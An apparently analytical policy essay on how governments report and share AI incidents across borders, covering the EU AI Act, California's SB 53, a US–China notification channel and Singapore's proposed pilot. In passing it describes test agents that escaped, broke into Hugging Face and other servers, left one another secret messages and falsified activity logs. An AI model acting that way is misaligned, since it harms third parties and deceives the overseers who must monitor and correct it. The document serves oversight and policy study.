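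The same practices define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers can share both kinds of event with the three agencies. The agencies also want developers to keep logs that nobody can change undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root causes, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before they resume. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over a package server would clearly have qualified. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer that expects to lose by disclosing such an event can decline to do so.

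### After the report arrives

Inside the EU, incident reports are supposed to cross borders. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules and that the problem extends beyond its own territory, Article 79 requires it to also tell the other member states what it found and what it has ordered the company to do. Reports on general-purpose models go directly to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

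Beyond the EU, the duties turn into permissions:

| From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| National authority in the EU | European Commission | Must notify immediately |
| National authority in the EU | Other member states | Must inform them if a breach of the rules extends beyond its territory |
| Commission or member state | Government outside the EU | May share confidential information under a confidentiality arrangement |
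| California | US federal government | May share |
| California | Foreign government | Not among the listed recipients |

Article 78(5) of the AI Act gives the EU this permission. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that the AI Office will soon hold information useful to American public safety, and they urge the United States to set up the necessary arrangement. Even with such an arrangement, a country could not demand a particular report.

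SB 53 allows California to share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies. If the law had covered the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics service, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, because its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. That deadline fell two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. California could then have told the federal government, which could have told Australia, but SB 53 would not have required either to do so.

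California law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it sends no reports to the state. Accepting a federal rule would spare companies from reporting twice and bring the information closer to the people who deal with foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws instead restrict a state's power to share what it learns from assessments of internal AI use.

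Data protection law can produce a report in the victim's country without help from the developer's country. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that British and EU duties to report a breach of personal data still apply when no human carried out the attack. The organisation that controls the data has to make the report, so if an agent reached patients' records in an EU hospital, the hospital would notify its own regulator. It could do so only after noticing the intrusion. Fischer and Presta also say that most reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

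The European Commission's *AI Act* page on incident reporting says the EU wants its approach to match international work such as the OECD's common reporting framework. A common format would make reports easier to exchange, but it would not give authorities a reason to send them abroad.

### Two answers to the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first serious test of these rules. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

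Arnold and Llerena explain why the law might not apply. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require physical or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused neither. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
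3. The way it does so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, outside investigators found in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the first condition much easier to meet than it seemed at the time of the hearing.

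Opinions differ on whether the second condition is met. KQED, a public broadcaster, says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. Their reading seems closer to the wording of the law, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question.

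The third condition is the hardest to meet. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so it is far from a catastrophe. But agents that escape, cooperate and falsify logs are some evidence that a worse incident could go unnoticed. The law doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes developers settle such questions before they report, although the purpose of a report is to give the authorities the information to answer them.

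In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the breach was reportable, for two reasons.

One doubt is whether the breach did enough harm to count as a serious incident, since it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no obvious serious damage to property. But Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. So does the Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed. A signatory could therefore have good reason to report the breach even if a court might later find that the Act did not require it.

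The other doubt is whether the reporting rules cover testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside them because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception seems meant for planned trials, not a laboratory test that reaches the internet by accident. Küsters's argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale. Arnold and Llerena name two models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and one they describe as unreleased, so the exemption might cover only the second.

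All three of the 2026 incidents examined earlier happened while developers were testing or researching with their own models. If Küsters is right, the EU's reporting duty does not cover this stage, when developers run their most capable systems with the fewest safeguards. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are asking more generally how far the EU's powers extend when systems escape from tests.

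OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report about a May incident, revealed by independent researchers, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

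Even specialists can't always tell what a company has reported. Hennis wrote that OpenAI had reported its agents' takeover of a German website, but Euractiv said ten days later that it had not. Hennis also notes that the Commission would not say when the report it received had arrived, so outsiders can't check whether it came "without undue delay".

The EU report did lead to more questions. The AI Office judged the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), began investigating both. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. A foreign government would first need to know where it was affected, and the Commission apparently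 still had to ask this months after the breach.

On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies could begin that month or in January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published by an AI governance research organisation in September 2026, uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for wider duties. Most of its recommendations would produce better lessons:

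| Recommendation | Mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Lessons |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Both |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Lessons |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Both |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Lessons |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | Both |
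| Require repair plans, check them, and share lessons across the industry | Lessons |

The Hugging Face investigation shows why independence matters. OpenAI let outside researchers in voluntarily, but Mission Local reports that it limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore left out the warning signs from May, which might have taught other developers how a company comes to overlook them. A public investigator with legal powers could have set its own scope.

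Better tracing would help with warnings too. If Hugging Face had known at once that the agents were OpenAI's, it could have asked OpenAI to shut them down. A foreign victim that could identify the developer as quickly would have less reason to suspect a hostile government.

Sharing lessons "across industry" could spread them abroad, since AI companies work in many countries, but a foreign government would benefit only if it or its own developers received them. None of the seven recommendations concerns notice to other governments. Arnold and Llerena do propose sharing with other governments, but only selected information and only with close allies. Country B might not be an ally or a country that A would choose.

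### Liability, confidentiality and burden

The more candid a report is, the more it can help someone suing or prosecuting the company. Hoefer notes that a good report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. The Code of Practice tries to reassure developers by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This statement has some value, but it doesn't prevent a court from using the facts in the report.

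Suppose a developer faces an expected loss of 40 from lawsuits if it reports an incident candidly. Silence carries an expected loss of only 25, from a one-in-four chance of discovery and a penalty of 100, so the developer doesn't report. A safe harbour that halved the expected loss from lawsuits to 20 would persuade it to report. The developer would still face foreign courts, though, which matters more if the victims are abroad.

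Arnold and Llerena add that companies that disclose voluntarily attract more scrutiny than secretive ones. The EU cases could strengthen that impression, although OpenAI could not have avoided attention by staying silent once the breach was public.

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it also makes the reports less useful to others. In California, the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions legislators receive may omit what companies call trade secrets. Some of this secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but a developer in country C may not be able to work out which server to check from a yearly summary without names or technical detail.

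Staff can't repair systems while they are writing reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where quick reporting would hinder containment, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report later. They would allow more time for reporting most events, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face, and let companies combine some reports and remove names. This would reduce the burden without losing much of the lesson. It would work for a warning only if the first notice went promptly to whoever was in danger, which may be a hospital in another country rather than a regulator.

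A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be, the company can avoid reporting problems by doing a superficial assessment. Governments that fear the reporting penalty have the same reason not to look for disease. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum standards for the assessments.

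### Duties owed to authorities at home

The legal duties mainly serve oversight, the third purpose in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, because they let a regulator question the company and, in the EU, fine it. Of the other two purposes, they serve learning better than containment. The Code of Practice calls for root causes, Article 73 requires an investigation, and the federal practices go furthest. But the state laws, though compulsory, require little more than a date and a summary, and none of these rules requires a regulator to publish a full account that developers elsewhere could learn from.

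Only the EU's rules create real cross-border duties, and only among its member states. If country B is outside the EU, it has no right under any of these rules to the Monday message or the later lesson. It could still get them if A's government or developer chose to share them, or through an agreement made before the incident.

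## What governments have agreed or proposed to tell one another about AI incidents

Some governments have begun to arrange directly with one another to share the information that AI laws don't guarantee them. Two of these efforts closely match the two kinds of report. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for urgent notices. In October Singapore proposed that interested countries pool reports of AI failures and near misses to learn from them.

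### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, announced the American proposal on 20 September after talks in New York with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a channel. The two governments published separate statements, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

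| Occasion | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in New York, 20 September | A "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security | Talks on issues "relating to AI" |
| After the Washington summit, 25–26 September | A channel for "SI incidents"; next exchange by November | A channel for "AI incidents"; next exchange in November |
| Bessent's speech in New York, November | A direct way to give swift notice of serious incidents involving either side's models | No matching statement |
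| Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, 19 November | Opposition to global rules that could stifle AI | Coordination against security risks; no specific mechanism |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". The difference may be only in wording, but if the US came to use "SI" only for the most advanced systems, the two governments would disagree about what the channel covers.

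Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each side would tell the other. The threshold for reporting matters partly because so many cases could qualify. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese technology site, cites a count by the British research organisation CLTR of 306 cases of AI out of control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day. A desk that received all of them would soon stop treating any as urgent, while a threshold that let through one in a hundred would produce about three notices a month.

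A second difficulty, according to the commentary, is who decides that a threat is serious. China wants reciprocal terms and doesn't want one side to set the threshold alone. A case from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, shows why this could be contentious. An American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

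Once the commanders had called off the boarding, a warning would have been pointless because China had nothing left to protect. But the near miss held an obvious lesson for any armed force that uses chatbots. If the troops had gone aboard, Washington would also have had an urgent reason to explain that the operation was based on an error. Washington could exclude such cases as military matters if it set the reporting threshold alone, but a shared threshold might oblige it to admit the mistake to China.

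Huxiu suggests that this episode led to the channel, because the talks in New York began two days after CNN's report. Neither government has made that connection, and the order of events is weak evidence for it. In May, Bessent was already describing talks with China about safeguards for powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. CNN's report may have hastened an agreement that the two governments would have reached anyway.

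It is just as uncertain who would operate the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on the question. Bessent has led the American side, but a finance ministry isn't an obvious place for staff who may have to contact hospitals at night. When Huxiu published its commentary, China had not said which agency would answer.

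The governments have also not said what the receiver of a notice should do. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for notices and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical accident as an attack. If Washington can't tell whether Beijing would answer a notice with a technical question, a ban on American software or a military alert, it also can't estimate the reporting penalty, and it may delay the notice while officials argue about the penalty.

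A Chinese official close to the negotiations blamed a lack of time and said the two countries would take up the specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天). The outlet says they need to settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also gives the channel a second purpose, arguing that without notices nobody can build up the record of cases needed to see how the risks are changing. This is an argument for sharing lessons, although the notices it describes are warnings.

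### Whether the November exchange took place

In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, Bessent said the United States wanted the next exchange to cover the channel, checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over consequential decisions. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he also hoped to compare methods of testing models, and that he expected the talks to happen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

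Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. It is less clear whether officials held their separate exchange. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for it. On 24 November an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it only as scheduled for that month.

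It is therefore uncertain whether the exchange took place, and no public account describes it as having a threshold, a duty desk or a rule on how to respond. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The nuclear centres as a model

Commentators often propose modelling the channel on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The American and Russian centres are open day and night and exchange notices required by arms control agreements. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes two advantages of copying them. The centres give rivals a way to clarify an action that might otherwise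 start a war. Their short, standard messages could also make governments think through technical and organisational details they would otherwise leave vague.

Al-Sayed's main criticism is that the US government may not have the information it would need to report. A government that moves a missile knows it has done so, understands what the move means and can report it. With AI, the developer has this knowledge, and some of the break-ins of 2026 became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that such a centre would be pointless unless the state also regulated AI companies and held them accountable, and warns that messages between governments could draw attention away from the developers' own failures.

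In the example of the escaped agent, engineers in country A notice the agent at 06:15. Suppose the developer takes six hours to tell its government, the government takes three to check the story, and country B takes two to reach its hospitals. With an instant line between the capitals, the warning arrives at 17:15 and is worth about 31. If the message instead spends three hours passing through embassies, it arrives at 20:15 and is worth nothing, so the line adds about 31. If the developer also told its government within one hour instead of six, the warning would arrive over the line at 12:15 and be worth about 106, so faster reporting by the developer adds more than twice as much as the line does.

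OpenAI took 29 days to write to Australia about the Medicare break-in. A hotline between Washington and Canberra could not have shortened that delay unless OpenAI had first told Washington.

The criticism applies more to the domestic rules behind the centres than to the centres themselves. Private companies also run many nuclear power plants, but governments can still send notice of an accident because they license the plants and require operators to report. The same arrangement could work for AI, though setting it up would probably take more effort in the United States than in China, which already had a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI by November 2025. The United States might then have more incidents to report but know less about its own developers.

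Hours before the White House announced the channel, staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). It argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Staff at the nuclear centres regularly test their line and handle routine notices about weapons and inspections. An AI channel reserved for emergencies might go unused for months, and the first message would then reach someone who had never dealt with the sender and didn't know what a normal notice looked like.

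A channel built for warnings might need routine traffic to keep it in working order, and harmless lessons could provide it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, although distrust may hinder even those. If each side sent one short account a month of a fault it had already repaired, the two desks would exchange 24 messages in a year and get to know each other's formats, staff and errors, even if the lessons themselves were of modest value.

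### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made his proposal on 28 October at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), which draws on remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office, gives the details. Governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures, including those that caused no harm and those that no existing law requires them to report. The participants would proceed in stages:

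1. Agree on categories of incident and on the details to record.
2. Look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports.
3. Test the process and identify practical problems.
4. Decide whether a wider arrangement would work.

Taking part would be voluntary, and the exchange would protect security and commercial secrets. Wong cited aviation, where studying incidents and near misses has helped improve safety standards.

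The most unusual feature is that the reports would come from users. Wong's reason is that most information about the safety of advanced models now comes from their developers, who don't see everything that happens to their customers. Users also have less to fear from reporting. A developer that describes its own failure may lose business, while a hospital would be describing a failure of somebody else's product. In the earlier example, a lesson worth 5 to each of 20 states stayed secret because disclosing it meant a loss of 30. If a user can report the same failure at a loss of 2, a single foreign state would gain by compensating the user.

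However, users may not know what caused the failure they are reporting. The hospitals in country B could report the break-in but not explain how the agent had escaped. A pool of users' reports would therefore be more useful for showing that a failure is common than for finding its cause.

How quickly countries can recognise a fault by pooling reports depends on how many of them join. The faulty model described earlier fails 20 times a day across 40 countries. If users report one failure in 20, each country gets a report about every 40 days. If analysts need ten similar reports to recognise a pattern, one country needs 400 days, five countries that pool their reports need 80, and all 40 need ten. Analysts in a small pilot would recognise the fault much sooner than those in a single country, but developers might have replaced the model by then.

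NASA's scheme for pilots also depended on immunity from penalties and a host they trusted. Wong's outline doesn't yet offer a comparable reward or name a body to hold the reports. Finland and Norway said experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the proposed trial.

### Other initiatives

Wong had earlier endorsed a call, issued on 21 September, for control of the most advanced models. The call urges governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and UN members to consider an international institution. It also asks companies for tests and independent evaluation. It isn't binding, and "reports of serious safety incidents" could mean an urgent message or an analysis a year later.

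The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is closer to an arrangement for warnings because it promises shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, but OpenAI and Anthropic did, so two of the companies most likely to have incidents to report have made the promise themselves. This partly answers the objection that governments don't hold the information, provided the companies send alerts without waiting for a government to ask.

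The OECD's two schemes are mainly for learning from past incidents. Its incident monitor collects press reports from around the world, so it can show which kinds of harm are becoming more common. However, it seldom has the technical details that another developer needs. The OECD's common reporting framework lists what an incident report should include. Governments that use it could compare their reports, but it doesn't require them to exchange any.

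The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has proposed a six-pillar infrastructure for cross-border AI incidents. The Berkman Klein Center's notice *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* quotes The Future Society's judgement that existing mechanisms for "sharing and responding" are inadequate. Because the proposal covers both sharing and responding, it would have to serve both kinds of report.

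| Initiative | Kind of report | Status | Receiver | What the receiver could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Warning | Agreed, with no public rules | The other government | Protect its systems; avoid mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Singapore's pilot | Lesson | Voluntary proposal | Countries that take part | Compare failures; check its own systems |
| Call of 21 September | Either | Non-binding appeal | Other governments | Depends on when the report arrives and what it contains |
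| Paris Call | Warning | Voluntary promise | Not specified in detail | Act on an alert that arrives in time |
| OECD monitor | Lesson | Public collection | Anyone | Study trends |
| OECD reporting framework | Mainly lesson | Voluntary format | Whoever receives reports under national rules | Compare reports from different countries |
| The Future Society's proposal | Both | Proposal | Governments that adopt it | Coordinate a response; learn from past incidents |

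### Do rivals agree on warnings first?

Based on the argument about incentives, we would expect rivals to agree more easily on warnings than on lessons, because each has a large stake in the other's warnings and fears that its own accidents will look like attacks. We would also expect schemes for sharing lessons to remain voluntary and small, because each country would rather read others' lessons than contribute its own.

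At first sight, the events of autumn 2026 fit both. The two leading AI powers agreed on a channel for warnings within a week of the first public proposal, and they chose a bilateral arrangement over a wider one. The main new scheme for sharing lessons is a voluntary pilot that Wong expects smaller groups of interested countries to take forward.

In older nuclear cases, warnings did not always come before lessons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear weapons accidents, long before they shared lessons about power plants. But for power plants, governments could exchange lessons through the IAEA from 1983, three years before they adopted the convention on early notification. They evidently considered lessons about problems such as faulty pumps harmless enough to exchange even during the Cold War.

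Aviation is an exception to the second prediction, because Annex 13 obliges states to investigate accidents and publish the results. Many states publish late or not at all, so the incentive to neglect other countries' needs may affect how well states comply with a duty rather than whether they accept one. Voluntary status doesn't distinguish the two kinds of AI report either, since neither the US–China channel nor the Paris Call has published penalties for failing to report. A pilot is small by design, so its size in the first month is weak evidence about free-riding.

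Secrecy could explain the same pattern without free-riding. A warning can consist of an account name and four addresses, while a lesson may reveal how a developer tests its best models. The United States and China have good reason to guard such details. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative kept controls on chip exports out of the September talks, and that earlier that month US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. Close allies already exchange more sensitive intelligence, so they are likely to share lessons freely if secrecy is the main obstacle, but still to contribute too little if the main obstacle is free-riding. Singapore's pilot could help distinguish the two explanations if friendly countries join and someone counts what each sends.

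A simpler explanation is that the channel commits the two sides to almost nothing. Neither has publicly accepted a threshold, a deadline or a penalty, so either can join and still keep quiet whenever a report would hurt it. In the earlier example of unequal partners, a country that has the information to report in nine incidents out of ten loses an average of 38.5 per incident if it always reports. The United States proposed the channel even though it may be in that position. American companies developed the models in all three of the incidents examined earlier, although Chinese developers may simply have disclosed less.

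Either of two changes to the example would make the proposal sensible. The first is that Washington is very afraid China will mistake an accident for an attack. If a prompt notice is worth another 60 to the sender, reporting leaves it only 5 worse off, and the exchange brings an average gain of 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 5 = 15.5 per incident. The second is that Washington expects to report only when reporting suits it. It then gives up nothing and still hopes to receive China's warnings, worth 20 on average. But if Beijing reasons the same way, neither side sends warnings and neither gains anything.

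If the United States and China agreed to notify each other because they feared a mistake, we would expect them to send notices when one country's agent enters the other's systems, even if the notices are embarrassing. If they agreed because it required little of them, they will keep the channel but seldom use it. There is no public record of a notice yet, so we can't tell from the agreement alone which explanation is right.

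Summit politics may explain the timing. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the Washington meeting as producing few breakthroughs and lists the channel alongside coal sales and the transfer of two pandas. Leaders who want something to announce will favour an agreement that needs no law, money or inspectors. That motive doesn't explain why they chose warnings, because they could also have announced a joint library of past incidents. The Trump administration's hostility to international institutions may have contributed to that choice. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan, and a channel between two capitals raises fewer fears of that than a shared institution would.

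Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think there would be talks with China on AI if China were ahead, The Daily Signal reported, and that the United States would set out its own best practices and then spread them to the world. The incentive argument suggests instead that exchanging warnings becomes more attractive as the two sides become more equal, because each can then expect to be the receiver about half the time. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in a ranking based on users' preferences, enough to win about 55 per cent of direct comparisons. With so narrow a gap, the agreement could reflect American confidence or a growing belief in both capitals that the next warning might come from either side.
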